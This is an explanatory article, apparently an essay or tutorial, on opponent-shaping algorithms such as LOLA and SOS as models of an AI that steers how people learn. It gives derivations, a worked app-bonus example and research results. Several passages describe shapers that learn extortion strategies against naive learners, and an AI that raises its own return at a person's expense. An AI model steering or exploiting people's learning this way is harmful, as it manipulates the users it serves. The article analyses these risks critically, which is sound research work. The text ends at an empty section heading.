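# Opponent-shaping algorithms as models of an AI that steers how a person learns

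## An agent that anticipates another's learning

Opponent shaping is a technique in multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment. An ordinary learning program adjusts to what the others do now. A program that uses opponent shaping also considers how its actions will affect what the others learn, and chooses them partly for that effect. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) introduced LOLA, which they believed to be the first algorithm of this kind, and tested it on pairs of programs playing simple games. They used the word "opponent" for convenience, and the method also applies when the two sides have interests in common. "Learner" is a plainer name for the party whose behaviour changes with experience, and "shaper" for the party that takes those changes into account.

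Some AI systems already train on people who are learning. *Learning to Prompt* (Chang, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) describes a tutor for Dutch high-school students that runs on a large language model. A small network, the router, uses the subject and topic to pick one of 20 teaching prompts, each with its own strategy, such as guiding the student with questions. Another language model then scores the session on 14 features, including student understanding, and the score is used to update the router. The team first trained the router on simulated students, where it scored 0.694, against 0.647 for the prompt already in use. In March and April 2026, they tested it with daily updates in 656 conversations with 359 real students, where it scored about the same as the old prompt (0.565 against 0.569).

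The students also adapt. They may learn some geography, but they may also learn how the tutor responds, so a student who finds that wrong guesses bring hints might start guessing. The router cannot plan for this because Chang and colleagues treat each session as a complete problem with a single decision, and the router gets no reward for what a student does next week. A shaper in the router's place would choose today's prompt by considering how it might change what the student does next week.

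### Policies, returns and naive learners

Reinforcement learning terms can describe both the shaper and the learner. Let $a$ be the shaper, which is an AI system in the cases of interest, and $h$ the learner, who may be human.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Adjustable numbers, the parameters, fix the rule. In a neural network they are the connection weights; in a small game they can be the probabilities themselves. With $\theta$ for the parameters, $u$ for an action and $s$ for a situation, the policy is

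$$\pi_\theta(u \mid s).$$

Each action brings a reward, which is just a number. The return adds up the rewards from now on and gives later ones less weight, a practice called discounting. A discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, sets how fast the weight falls:

$$R = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Foerster and colleagues used $\gamma = 0.96$ in the game described below, so a reward 17 rounds away counted for about half as much as an immediate one. The tutor's router, by contrast, gives no weight to anything after the present session.

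Returns vary with luck, so the useful quantity is the average. The value function gives the return that a player can expect, and it depends on both players' parameters because each player's rewards depend on what the other does:

$$V_a(\theta_a, \theta_h) = \mathbb{E}[R_a], \qquad V_h(\theta_a, \theta_h) = \mathbb{E}[R_h].$$

Some small change to the parameters would raise this value fastest. The gradient, written $\nabla$, is the direction of that change, and a gradient step moves the parameters a short distance along it, with a step size (or learning rate) $\eta$:

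$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \, \nabla_{\theta} V.$$

A naive learner takes such steps to improve its own return and treats everyone else as a fixed part of the environment. Its update is

$$\Delta\theta_h = \eta \, \nabla_{\theta_h} V_h(\theta_a, \theta_h), \quad \text{with } \theta_a \text{ held constant.}$$

"Naive" is a technical term here. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes this kind of training as typical. The tutor's router is a naive learner in the same sense, even though its environment consists of teenagers. Whether the teenagers are also naive learners is an empirical question. Modeling a person this way means assuming that the person follows a gradient, or something close to one, and ignores how the machine will change in response.

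### The iterated prisoner's dilemma

Most work on opponent shaping starts from one game, in which two players simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect. Foerster and colleagues used the payoffs below, with the row player's payoff first.

| | Column player cooperates | Column player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player cooperates** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Row player defects** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

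The row player gains one point by defecting, whatever the column player does. It gets 0 instead of −1 if the column player cooperates, and −2 instead of −3 if the column player defects. The same is true for the column player. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium in a single round, meaning the only pair of policies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. Yet both players would do better if both cooperated.

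In the iterated version, the same two players meet repeatedly and can respond to earlier rounds. A player following tit-for-tat, the best-known policy for this game, cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Two players who both follow it earn −1 each per round, compared with −2 each for two who always defect. Both pairs of policies are among the infinitely many equilibria of the infinitely repeated game, so we cannot use equilibrium theory to predict where two learners will end up.

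In practice, naive learners tend to end up in mutual defection. Foerster and colleagues gave each player a policy of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. At the end of training, pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 a round across 50 runs, which corresponds to almost constant mutual defection.

Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, explain the pull towards defection with a slightly simpler model. Their players respond only to the other's last move, and discounting plays no part. A policy then has two parameters: $p$, the chance of cooperating after the other player cooperated, and $q$, the chance of cooperating after the other player defected. The difference $r = p - q$ is the player's degree of reciprocity. It equals 1 for tit-for-tat and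 0 for anyone who always cooperates or always defects. Cooperating costs a player $c$ and gives the other player $b$. (The table above is the case $c = 1$, $b = 2$, once we add 2 to every payoff.)

Now suppose that one player cooperates a little more often. Each extra unit of cooperation costs that player $c$. The other player responds by cooperating more, by $r$ units, and this is worth $br$. The gradient therefore points towards cooperation only when the other player's reciprocity satisfies

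$$r > c/b,$$

which for these payoffs means above one half. If $p$ and $q$ are random numbers between 0 and 1, only one policy in eight clears that bar. Most learners thus begin with a partner who does not repay cooperation, and they learn to cooperate less. In the end their own reciprocity shrinks towards zero as well, and with it goes any reason the partner had to cooperate.

Selfish learners in this set-up strongly tend toward mutual defection, but they do not always end there. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 gradient learners at once and found that the whole population slid into defection when all had the same learning rate. When the rates varied enough, the slow learners kept reciprocating long enough for the population to settle on a forgiving version of tit-for-tat. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found that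 agents collapsed into defection when they trained only against another learner, but learned to cooperate when half of their games were against fixed policies drawn at random. Results for two identical learners who meet only each other may generalize poorly to a system with thousands of different users.

However, a naive learner holds its partner's parameters constant when it computes its gradient, so the gradient omits any benefit that arrives only after the partner has learned. For example, if a player became more reciprocal, cooperation would become rewarding for the partner, whose next update would then move towards cooperation.

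### Predicting an update and trying to change it

One remedy is to forecast. Zhang and Lesser (2010), in *Multi-Agent Learning with Policy Prediction*, had each player estimate where the other's next gradient step would lead and adjust to that forecast policy instead of the current one. In the notation above, the player follows

$$\nabla_{\theta_a} V_a(\theta_a, \theta_h + \Delta\theta_h), \quad \text{with } \Delta\theta_h \text{ held constant.}$$

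Forecasting helps with stability. Zhang and Lesser proved that in games with two players and two actions, where a policy is a single probability, the players' strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium if at least one player forecasts a short way ahead and the other uses either the same method or plain gradient ascent. Earlier work on plain gradient ascent had guaranteed only that the average payoffs would converge. But convergence does not bring cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs in the table and one probability of cooperating for each player, the gradient is −1 whatever the forecast, so both players learn to defect.

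A shaper treats the learner's update as something that its own behaviour affects. It tries to raise

$$V_a\big(\theta_a,\ \theta_h + \Delta\theta_h(\theta_a)\big),$$

where $\Delta\theta_h(\theta_a)$ says that the size and direction of the learner's step depend on the shaper's parameters. The formula looks almost the same as the forecaster's, and the whole difference lies in whether $\Delta\theta_h$ stays constant when the player works out its gradient. LOLA does not hold it constant, and so adds a term to the naive gradient for the shaper's effect on the learner's next step.

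Wolfe and Plotkin's model illustrates the difference between forecasting a learner's update and shaping it. The learner's gradient contains the factor $br - c$, where $r$ is now the shaper's reciprocity; for the payoffs in the table this is $2r - 1$. At a reciprocity of 0.4 the factor is −0.2, and the next update makes the learner less cooperative. At 0.6 the factor is +0.2, and the update makes the learner more cooperative. A forecaster whose reciprocity is 0.4 expects a less cooperative partner and adjusts to that partner. A shaper has a reason to raise its reciprocity, even if that lowers its payoff in the meantime, because doing so changes what the learner learns.

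The shaper can influence the learner's gradient only because policies in the iterated game can depend on earlier rounds. In the one-round game, the gradient is −1 whatever the shaper does.

Developers already train AI tutors to influence simulated students, though in a more limited way. *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025) uses reinforcement learning on whole conversations with a simulated student to train a tutor to guide the student to the right answer. The student model is fixed, so it has no updates to forecast or shape, although its replies depend on what the tutor has written so far. *StudentSim* (2026) comes closer to rewarding a change in the learner, because its chess tutor's reward depends partly on the quality of the revised move a simulated student chooses after reading the tutor's guidance. Neither set-up needs an opponent-shaping algorithm or follows a student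 through many rounds of learning.

### Behaviour, beliefs and preferences

In the prisoner's dilemma, the payoff table fixes what each player counts as good, and learning changes only the player's policy. In people, learning could change at least three things: what they do, what they believe and what they want.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in its discussion of preference change, distinguishes changes that come through beliefs from changes in values or tastes. Someone may prefer fluoride toothpaste because she thinks fluoride prevents cavities, and drop the preference when she stops thinking so, though she still wants healthy teeth. Someone else may tire of one brand of mustard and come to like another better without learning anything new about mustard. Both people change what they buy, so an observer who sees only their purchases can't tell which kind of change occurred.

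Clicks can also reflect what people believe about an algorithm, not just what they like. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, using 750 participants and a music player they had built. They told some participants that the algorithm learned mainly from "likes" and "dislikes", and others that it learned mainly from how long people listened. The first group used the buttons 1.9 times as much as the second. The experimenters assigned these descriptions at random and controlled the actual recommendations, so differences in musical taste are unlikely to explain the result. Participants changed their behaviour according to what they believed about the algorithm, so a company that inferred their tastes directly from the buttons would have got them wrong.

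Nearly half of the experiment's participants also reported that they deliberately steer the recommendations on platforms they use, and some said they ignore things they like to avoid getting too much of the same. They anticipate how a machine will learn from them and act to change it, so the person is the shaper, or at least tries to be. A model that treats every user as a naive learner leaves this out.

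Philosophers and economists disagree about whether preferences are anything beyond behaviour. Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change* (2023), treat a preference as a mental state that compares two options and helps to cause the choice between them. Many economists use the word as shorthand for a pattern of choices. On their usage, almost any lasting change in what a person chooses is a change of preference, so the toothpaste and mustard cases are no different. The mental-state reading distinguishes them, and any claim that an AI system altered what somebody wants, as opposed to what they do, depends on that reading. The economists Stigler and Becker raised a more radical doubt in 1977, arguing that stable preferences, together with changes in information, prices and income, can explain even addiction, fashion and the effects of marketing. The Stanford Encyclopedia expresses doubt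 that such explanations can cover every case. If they could, an AI system that seemed to change somebody's tastes would only have changed their information or their circumstances.

Changing someone's preferences is not always manipulation. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, distinguish preference change in general from permissible preference change and from manipulation. A pupil who comes to love chess because of a good tutor has acquired a new preference, but few people would say the tutor manipulated the pupil.

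Opponent-shaping algorithms raise two questions. The first is what they imply about an AI system trained against a person who learns. The experiments in this literature mostly pit programs against programs, often with exact knowledge of the learner's parameters and learning rule, and nobody has that knowledge of a person. The second is whether shaping a learner amounts to manipulating its preferences. In the standard models it cannot, because the learner's rewards never change, so the question arises only in models that let them change. Preferences may also shift without a shaper. Franklin and colleagues regard preference change as a side effect of systems that alter people's behaviour, and a recommender could have that side effect even if its training took no account of how its users learn.

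## Computing the effect of an action on the learner's next update

A shaper tries to raise $V_a(\theta_a, \theta_h + \Delta\theta_h(\theta_a))$, its own expected return after the learner's next update. To do this by gradient steps, it must compute how a small change in its own parameters, $\theta_a$, would alter that return. Part of the effect comes from changing the learner's update, and LOLA gives a formula for that part.

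### Deriving the update

The derivation assumes that the learner is naive and will take one gradient step, $\Delta\theta_h = \eta \, \nabla_{\theta_h} V_h(\theta_a, \theta_h)$. The step size $\eta$ is the shaper's guess, and *COLA* (2022) points out that it may differ from the learner's real learning rate.

If the step is small, a straight line is a good approximation to the shaper's return at the learner's new parameters. This is a first-order Taylor expansion:

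$$V_a(\theta_a, \theta_h + \Delta\theta_h) \approx V_a(\theta_a, \theta_h) + (\Delta\theta_h)^{T} \, \nabla_{\theta_h} V_a(\theta_a, \theta_h).$$

The last part multiplies the expected change in each of the learner's parameters by how much the shaper's return changes per unit change in that parameter, then adds up the results. This linear approximation can be badly wrong for large steps. Suppose the shaper wants a number $y$ to be close to 1, so that $V_a = -(y-1)^2$, and $y$ is now 0. If the learner jumps to $y = 3$, the approximation gives a return of 5, but the true return is −4.

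Now differentiate with respect to the shaper's own parameters. Both $\Delta\theta_h$ and $\nabla_{\theta_h} V_a$ depend on $\theta_a$, so the product rule gives two terms on top of the naive gradient:

$$\underbrace{\nabla_{\theta_a} V_a}_{\text{naive}} \;+\; \underbrace{(\nabla_{\theta_a}\nabla_{\theta_h} V_a)\,\Delta\theta_h}_{\text{forecast}} \;+\; \underbrace{\eta\,(\nabla_{\theta_a}\nabla_{\theta_h} V_h)\,\nabla_{\theta_h} V_a}_{\text{shaping}}.$$

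The forecast term adjusts the shaper's policy to where the learner is heading, which is what Zhang and Lesser's method does. Foerster and colleagues dropped it because they wanted LOLA to focus on changing the direction of the learner's step, and they left the effect of including it to future work. With $\delta$ for the shaper's own step size, the LOLA update is

$$\theta_a \leftarrow \theta_a + \delta\left[\nabla_{\theta_a} V_a + \eta\,(\nabla_{\theta_a}\nabla_{\theta_h} V_h)\,\nabla_{\theta_h} V_a\right].$$

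The shaping term is a product of two factors. $\nabla_{\theta_h} V_a$ is how a change in the learner would affect the shaper's return, and $\nabla_{\theta_a}\nabla_{\theta_h} V_h$ is how a change in the shaper would affect the learner's gradient. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, where each policy has five probabilities, the first is a list of five numbers and the second is a five-by-five table. Each entry in the table measures how much a small change in one of the shaper's probabilities would push the learner towards raising or lowering one of its own. If either factor is zero, the shaper has nothing to gain from shaping, either because changes in the learner don't affect its return or because it can't influence what the learner learns.

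In Wolfe and Plotkin's simpler model, both factors are positive. For each extra unit of cooperation from the learner, the shaper gains 2 points and loses $r$ points by reciprocating, where $r$ is the shaper's reciprocity. The net gain, $2 - r$, is positive for any $r$ between 0 and 1. The second factor is positive because the $2r - 1$ in the learner's gradient rises with $r$. The shaping term therefore favours more reciprocity. Whether the shaper's reciprocity increases depends on $\eta$, the weight of the shaping term relative to the naive gradient; with $\eta = 0$, the shaper is a naive learner.

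Since the forecast term and the shaping term come from the same objective, it is fair to ask which one produces cooperation. Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, put the forecast term back and reran the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Agents with the naive and forecast terms mostly defected. Agents with all three mostly played tit-for-tat, as the original LOLA agents had done without the forecast term. So the shaping term is what matters for cooperation in this game, and the omission in 2017 did not create the result. (The forecast term turned out to be useful for stability, which is the concern of later repairs to LOLA.)

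### A worked example

The following example is an illustration with made-up payoffs, small enough to solve by hand. An AI system runs an app and sets $x$, the bonus it pays for each visit. A person learns $y$, how often to visit. Their returns are

$$V_a = y - \frac{x^2}{2}, \qquad V_h = xy - \frac{y^2}{2}.$$

The AI earns a point per unit of visits, minus a rising penalty for the bonus. The person earns the bonus on every visit, minus a rising penalty for the time spent.

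If the AI and the person are both naive learners, the AI's gradient is $-x$, because a smaller bonus always saves money when visits are held constant. The person's gradient is $x - y$, so $y$ moves towards $x$. The AI cuts the bonus to zero, the person stops visiting, and both end with a payoff of 0 at $x = y = 0$.

Now let the AI use LOLA and assume that the person learns at rate $\eta = 0.5$. An extra visit is worth 1 to the AI, so $\partial V_a / \partial y = 1$. An extra unit of bonus raises the person's gradient by 1, so $\partial^2 V_h / \partial x \, \partial y = 1$. The shaping term is $0.5 \times 1 \times 1 = 0.5$, and the AI's full gradient becomes

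$$0.5 - x.$$

The bonus now settles at 0.5 and the person matches it, so $x = y = 0.5$. The AI gets 0.375 and the person gets 0.125, and both are better off than before. LOLA's two approximations introduce no error here. The forecast term is zero because $V_a$ contains no product of $x$ and $y$, and the straight-line approximation is exact because $V_a$ is linear in $y$.

The assumed learning rate affects where this ends, but the person's real rate does not, so long as the person eventually settles at $y = x$. If the AI's designers had assumed 0.1, the bonus would have stopped at 0.1, even with a person who learns five times as fast.

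### Looking further ahead

At $x = y = 0.5$ the AI is still leaving money on the table. If it raised the bonus slightly, the person would eventually raise $y$ by the same amount, but one-step look-ahead counts only the first half of that response. If the AI anticipates $M$ steps, the person closes a fraction $1 - (1-\eta)^M$ of the gap between $y$ and $x$, and the AI's gradient is

$$1 - (1 - 0.5)^M - x.$$

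Two steps of look-ahead give $x = 0.75$, three give 0.875, and the limit is 1.

That limit is the leader's optimum, the best the AI can do if it commits to a policy first and the person then adapts to it completely. A fully adapted person sets $y = x$, so the AI's return is $x - x^2/2$, which is highest at $x = 1$. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits and a follower responds. In this example, unlimited look-ahead accounts for the follower's full response, which naive learning ignores.

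In *The Good Shepherd*, Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022) used a training method close to this. Their shaper, which they call a mechanism, keeps one policy fixed while a simulated learner takes 50 gradient steps against it. They add up the shaper's returns over all 50 steps, adjust its policy to raise the total, and repeat with a new learner. The total includes the early steps, when the learner has not yet adapted, so the resulting policy falls a little short of the leader's optimum. In the bonus example, a shaper that had to choose one $x$ for 50 rounds with a person who learned at rate 0.5 would choose 0.96.

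Balaguer and colleagues tested this method on 12 two-player games with two actions each, averaging the results over five random seeds. In the prisoner's dilemma, the trained shaper clearly beat every alternative they tried, including fixed tit-for-tat and a shaper trained with LOLA against a naive learner. In the other 11 games, it only matched the best alternative. Planning for the whole course of someone's learning can therefore help, but in most of these small games a simple strategy did just as well.

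Looking several steps ahead also requires a better model of the learner. A one-step shaper must predict the learner's gradient correctly at only one point, while a shaper that anticipates 20 steps must do so at every point on a path the learner has not taken yet. Any error in the assumed learning rule carries over from each step to the next.

### What the learner gets out of it

So far the person has gained from the AI's look-ahead, but the formula does nothing to ensure this. Suppose that the bonus comes with notifications, which annoy the person whether or not she visits, and that the annoyance costs her $x$. Her return is now

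$$V_h = xy - \frac{y^2}{2} - x.$$

Her gradient is still $x - y$, because the new penalty does not depend on how much she visits, $y$. The mixed derivative is still 1. Both the AI's update and hers are therefore the same as before, and they end at the same point. But at $x = y = 0.5$ her payoff is now −0.375 instead of 0.125.

| Updates the AI anticipates | Final $x$ and $y$ | AI's return | Person's return | Person's return with the extra cost |
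|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (naive) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 | −0.375 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.469 | 0.281 | −0.469 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.492 | 0.383 | −0.492 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

In the original version, more look-ahead helps both parties. With the extra cost, it helps the AI at the person's expense, and in the end she loses exactly as much as the AI gains, but nothing in the AI's calculation distinguishes this case from the original.

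The same holds for LOLA in general. The learner's return enters the update only through $\nabla_{\theta_a}\nabla_{\theta_h} V_h$, so adding to $V_h$ any term that depends only on the shaper's parameters, however large and negative, doesn't change the shaper's behavior. The shaping term therefore depends on how the person learns, not on how well off she is. A designer who cared about the person would have to include her return in $V_a$. The example leaves out the option to delete the app, which often protects real users. If she could leave and receive a return of 0, she would prefer that to every outcome in the last column except the first.

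### Estimating the shaping term from play

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a short formula gives both players' expected returns, and software can differentiate it exactly. Most settings have no such formula, so the shaper has to estimate its gradients from samples of play.

The policy gradient is the standard method for estimating an ordinary gradient. For each action a player took, we can compute the direction to move its parameters that would make that action more likely. We then weight each direction by the return that followed and average over many games. The result estimates the gradient of the player's expected return, and moving the parameters along it makes actions that tended to precede good returns more likely.

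Foerster and colleagues extended this to the table of mixed derivatives in the shaping term. At each moment in a game, they multiply the directions for all the shaper's actions so far by the directions for all the learner's actions so far. They weight the result by the learner's discounted reward at that moment, then average over games. The estimate therefore picks out pairs of habits that go together with high rewards for the learner. For example, if the learner does well when it cooperates and the shaper reciprocates, the entry for that pair is positive. A shaper that reciprocates more often will then push the learner's gradient further towards cooperation. The estimate is correct on average because the two players choose their actions independently.

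This procedure needs three kinds of information that would be hard to get about a person. The first is the learner's parameters, which are needed to compute the directions. The second is the learner's rewards. A LOLA shaper's objective gives them no weight, but the shaper still needs them because they determine what the learner will learn. The third is data from many games in which neither policy changes. Foerster and colleagues used batches of 4,000 games between updates, and compared this to a maker of self-driving cars that collects data from its whole fleet and periodically sends out a new policy. With a person, the shaper could sample only one life, and the person may learn something during the first game.

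*DiCE* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2018) made the estimation more efficient. Its version of LOLA, called LOLA-DiCE, replaces the straight-line approximation with simulation. It copies the learner, plays games against the copy, updates the copy as a naive learner would, and repeats the games and the update for as many steps of look-ahead as the designer wants. The shaper then plays against the updated copy, and the software differentiates the shaper's return through the whole chain of updates. With batches of 64 games, LOLA-DiCE agents learned to cooperate in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, while the original LOLA showed no stable learning.

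Those results came from five runs, however, and may not be very robust. *A Theoretical Understanding of Gradient Bias in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that the official code used a single fixed random seed, and that performance with the default settings was highly sensitive to the choice of seed. Its experiments, averaged over ten seeds, showed that a poor estimate of the learner's simulated updates could make LOLA-DiCE fail, and identified noise in the estimated second derivatives as the main problem. If sampling noise can make the method fail when the learner is a known program in a game with two actions, it will be a serious obstacle when the learner is a person.

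Foerster and colleagues also tested a version in which the shaper has no access to the learner's parameters. The shaper instead estimates them by finding the values that make the learner's observed choices most probable. It uses these estimates in the update and keeps refitting them to recent data because the learner keeps changing. This version still assumes that the learner follows the gradient and that the shaper knows the learner's rewards. Methods that learn to shape by trial and error do not need the learner's parameters at all.

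### The 2017 experiments

Foerster and colleagues first had pairs of identical learners play the iterated prisoner's dilemma, with 50 training runs for each kind of learner. With exact gradients, two LOLA agents averaged −1.06 a round by the end of training. Naive pairs averaged −1.98, and full cooperation would give −1. With gradients estimated from play, LOLA agents averaged −1.17, slightly worse, and varied more from run to run.

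The paper also gives a probability that the agents play tit-for-tat. With exact gradients, it is 81.0% for LOLA and 20.8% for naive learners; with estimated gradients, it is 66.4% and 20.0%. These figures can't be shares of the runs, because if a fifth of the naive pairs had ended up cooperating through tit-for-tat and the rest had always defected, their average return would have been about −1.8. The average returns are a better guide to how much the agents cooperated.

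LOLA also affects learning in games that leave no room for cooperation. The team tested it on matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose at random. LOLA agents settled there almost every time, while naive learners never did. To exploit an opponent that favors one side of the coin, an agent must favor one side itself, and the opponent will take advantage of that in its next update. One explanation the team offers is that LOLA agents anticipate this.

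The most relevant result for an AI trained against a person is the one where only one side shapes the other. The table gives the average return per round for each pairing, with exact gradients. Ordinary LOLA assumes the other player is naive, while second-order LOLA assumes they use LOLA.

| First player | Second player | First player's return | Second player's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Naive | −1.99 | −1.99 |
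| LOLA | Naive | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| LOLA | LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |
| Second-order LOLA | Naive | −1.46 | −1.46 |
| Second-order LOLA | LOLA | −1.17 | −1.14 |

A player does better using LOLA than learning naively, whether the other player is a naive learner or a LOLA agent. Switching from LOLA to second-order LOLA lowers the player's return, from −1.04 to −1.17 against a LOLA agent and from −1.28 to −1.46 against a naive learner. Foerster and colleagues took this as a sign that LOLA does not lead to an arms race of ever more elaborate shapers, but they did not prove it, and they tested only methods that follow gradients.

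In a separate tournament, LOLA played against four other learning algorithms from the literature, none of which learns exactly as LOLA assumes. It still had the highest average return in the iterated prisoner's dilemma and finished near the middle in matching pennies. This is mild evidence that the assumed learning rule need not be exactly right. The evidence would be stronger if the tournament had included a fixed tit-for-tat player, because simple reciprocity can earn a high score in the prisoner's dilemma without any calculation of how the opponent learns.

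The last experiment used neural networks. In the Coin Game, a red agent and a blue agent move around a grid and pick up red and blue coins. An agent gets one point for any coin it takes, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses two points. If both take every coin they can, they average zero points. Over ten training runs, naive learners picked up coins regardless of colour. With LOLA, about 80% of the coins an agent collected were its own colour. This fell to about 60% when the agents had to infer each other's parameters. Since collecting coins regardless of colour gives about 50%, the agents kept only about a third of LOLA's effect when they relied on inference. Foerster and colleagues attribute the drop to noise in the inferred parameters, which the agents could not recover exactly because many different settings of a network produce the same behaviour.

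### Why the naive learner gains, but gains less

When a naive learner played against LOLA, the learner's return rose from −1.99 to −1.54. The learner gained because it updates only to increase its own return, so LOLA can get it to cooperate more only by making cooperation raise that return. LOLA does this by reciprocating some of the learner's cooperation.

But the shaper has no reason to reciprocate fully. In Wolfe and Plotkin's model, the learner moves toward cooperation whenever reciprocity $r$ is above one half, and any reciprocity beyond that threshold lowers the shaper's payoff. Higher reciprocity does make the learner move faster, since the learner's gradient is proportional to $2r - 1$, so a shaper that aims for cooperation soon will reciprocate more than the minimum.

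Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, found that shapers exploit this gap. They trained each shaper on its total return over the whole period in which a naive learner was learning, using exact gradients and the same game as above with every payoff two points higher. The resulting policies closely resembled the extortion strategies that Press and Dyson discovered in 2012. A player using one of these strategies gains, relative to mutual defection, a fixed multiple of what the other player gains.

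With a multiple of two, for example, one such strategy cooperates 80% of the time after the learner cooperates, and never after the learner defects. A learner who always cooperates gets −1.4 a round, while the extortioner gets −0.8, which is more than it could get from fair cooperation. The learner still has no better option. It would get −2 by always defecting, and the extortioner's reciprocity of 0.8 keeps the learner's gradient pointed towards cooperation.

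In the 2017 results, LOLA gained 0.72 a round over the mutual-defection payoff of −2, and the naive learner gained 0.46, a ratio of about 1.6. LOLA gained more, as Meulemans and colleagues' analysis would lead us to expect, but these figures are averages, so they do not show that LOLA had found an extortion strategy.

Two LOLA agents end up sharing equally, even though each is built to take advantage of a naive learner. Meulemans and colleagues explain this by the number of steps the agents look ahead. A LOLA agent simulates a naive learner, but starts the simulation from the other agent's current parameters. After a step or two, the simulated learner still behaves much like the real opponent, which is also a shaper and does not give in easily. The agent therefore learns to cooperate, because cooperation works against another shaper. After many steps, the simulated learner has drifted far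 from the real opponent and can be extorted.

They tested this with LOLA-DiCE and exact gradients, over 64 random seeds. Pairs of agents with few steps of look-ahead cooperated, but pairs with 20 steps earned low returns. To find out why, they froze one of the 20-step policies and trained a new naive learner against it. That learner ended up in unfair cooperation. The low returns had therefore come from two agents each trying to extort the other, not from agents that always defected.

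The fair outcome in the best-known LOLA results depended on both players shaping each other's learning. An AI trained against people who learn naively would have only the incentive to extort them, and more look-ahead would strengthen that incentive. People could make the outcome somewhat fairer by noticing what the AI is doing and holding out for better terms, and a developer could do so by limiting how far ahead the AI looks.

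## Correcting the shaper's prediction of the learner

LOLA can mispredict a learner even when the shaper knows the learner's parameters and rewards exactly. It can push players out of an arrangement that neither has a reason to leave. It assumes the other player is naive even when that player is shaping too. Its updates also depend on which numbers a designer uses to describe a policy. Researchers proposed SOS to fix the first of these three faults, COLA the second and POLA the third, and they tested all three methods with programs as the learners.

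### Leaving a settled arrangement

Letcher and colleagues demonstrated LOLA's instability with a game about a tandem whose two riders face opposite ways. The bike moves properly only if one rider pedals forwards about as hard as the other pedals backwards, but both find it easier to pedal forwards. If $f_a$ and $f_h$ are the two forces and $s$ is their sum, the returns are

$$V_a = 2f_a - s^2, \qquad V_h = 2f_h - s^2.$$

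Each rider's naive gradient is $2(1-s)$, so naive learners stop when the forces add up to 1. Neither can then gain by changing alone, and their returns average 0. (They would average 0.25 if the forces added up to one half, but each would then want to pedal harder.)

LOLA riders don't stop there. With the forecast term included, each rider's gradient is

$$\underbrace{2(1-s)}_{\text{naive}} \;-\; \underbrace{4\eta(1-s)}_{\text{forecast}} \;+\; \underbrace{4\eta s}_{\text{shaping}}.$$

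At $s = 1$ the naive term is zero. So is the forecast term, because a naive learner at this point has no next step to forecast. But the shaping term is $4\eta$, since each rider would still gain if the other eased off, and pedalling harder should make a naive partner do so. Both riders therefore push harder, and they come to rest only at

$$s = \frac{1-2\eta}{1-4\eta}.$$

For $\eta = 0.1$ this is 4/3, and the riders average −4/9 instead of 0. Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour "arrogant". Leaving out the forecast term, as the 2017 version of LOLA did, helps only a little, since the riders then stop at 1.25.

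Their fix, stable opponent shaping (SOS), multiplies the shaping term by a number $p$ between 0 and 1, which it recalculates at every step. With $p = 0$ the method is Zhang and Lesser's forecasting, and with $p = 1$ it is LOLA. If the shaping term points against the other two terms, SOS shrinks it if necessary so that it cancels at most a set fraction of them (half in the experiments). SOS also limits $p$ near a fixed point, where every player's naive gradient is zero. Once the naive gradients are small enough, $p$ can't exceed the square of their combined length, so the shaping term fades out as the players approach the fixed point.

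Suppose the riders have overshot to $s = 1.2$, with $\eta = 0.1$. The naive and forecast terms add up to −0.32 and the shaping term is 0.48, so a LOLA rider would pedal even harder. SOS cuts the shaping term to 0.16. The gradient is then −0.16, so the rider eases off.

Letcher and colleagues proved that SOS converges to a stable fixed point if it starts close enough and takes small enough steps. The proof holds for any number of players in any game with smooth returns, but it doesn't cover runs that start far away or show that the fixed point is a good one. It also requires fixed points to be isolated, which excludes the tandem game, where any two forces that add up to 1 form a fixed point. The evidence for that game is experimental. Across 300 runs, SOS riders always reached the right total and had an average return of 0, while LOLA riders averaged −4/9. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma,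 SOS agents mostly learned tit-for-tat and earned almost the same return as LOLA agents. Two tit-for-tat players are already in equilibrium, so a method that settles only at fixed points can still end up there.

For a person, a fixed point is something like a settled habit. Stability in this sense is unrelated to whether the person is better off, so an AI that leaves settled habits alone isn't necessarily good for them. In the bonus example from the previous section, the only fixed point has no bonus and no visits, so SOS settles there, and both the AI and the person miss the gains they would have had under LOLA. In the version with annoying notifications, the same restriction to fixed points spares the person a loss.

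LOLA's instability hurts two shapers, but it benefits a single shaper with a naive partner. Suppose one tandem rider uses LOLA with $\eta = 0.1$, the other is naive, and both take equal steps. The total force settles at 1.125, but the LOLA rider keeps increasing its force and the naive rider keeps reducing its own. The game sets no limit on the forces, so the LOLA rider's return rises forever and the naive rider's falls forever.

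*Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (Hutter, 2020) found something similar. Two SOS riders did better than two LOLA riders, but a LOLA rider exploited an SOS rider. The choice of algorithm was therefore a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side did better with LOLA whatever the other chose. A company whose system learns from its users would have the same incentive to choose LOLA, and the users couldn't respond by switching to LOLA themselves.

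### Steering a learner who steers back

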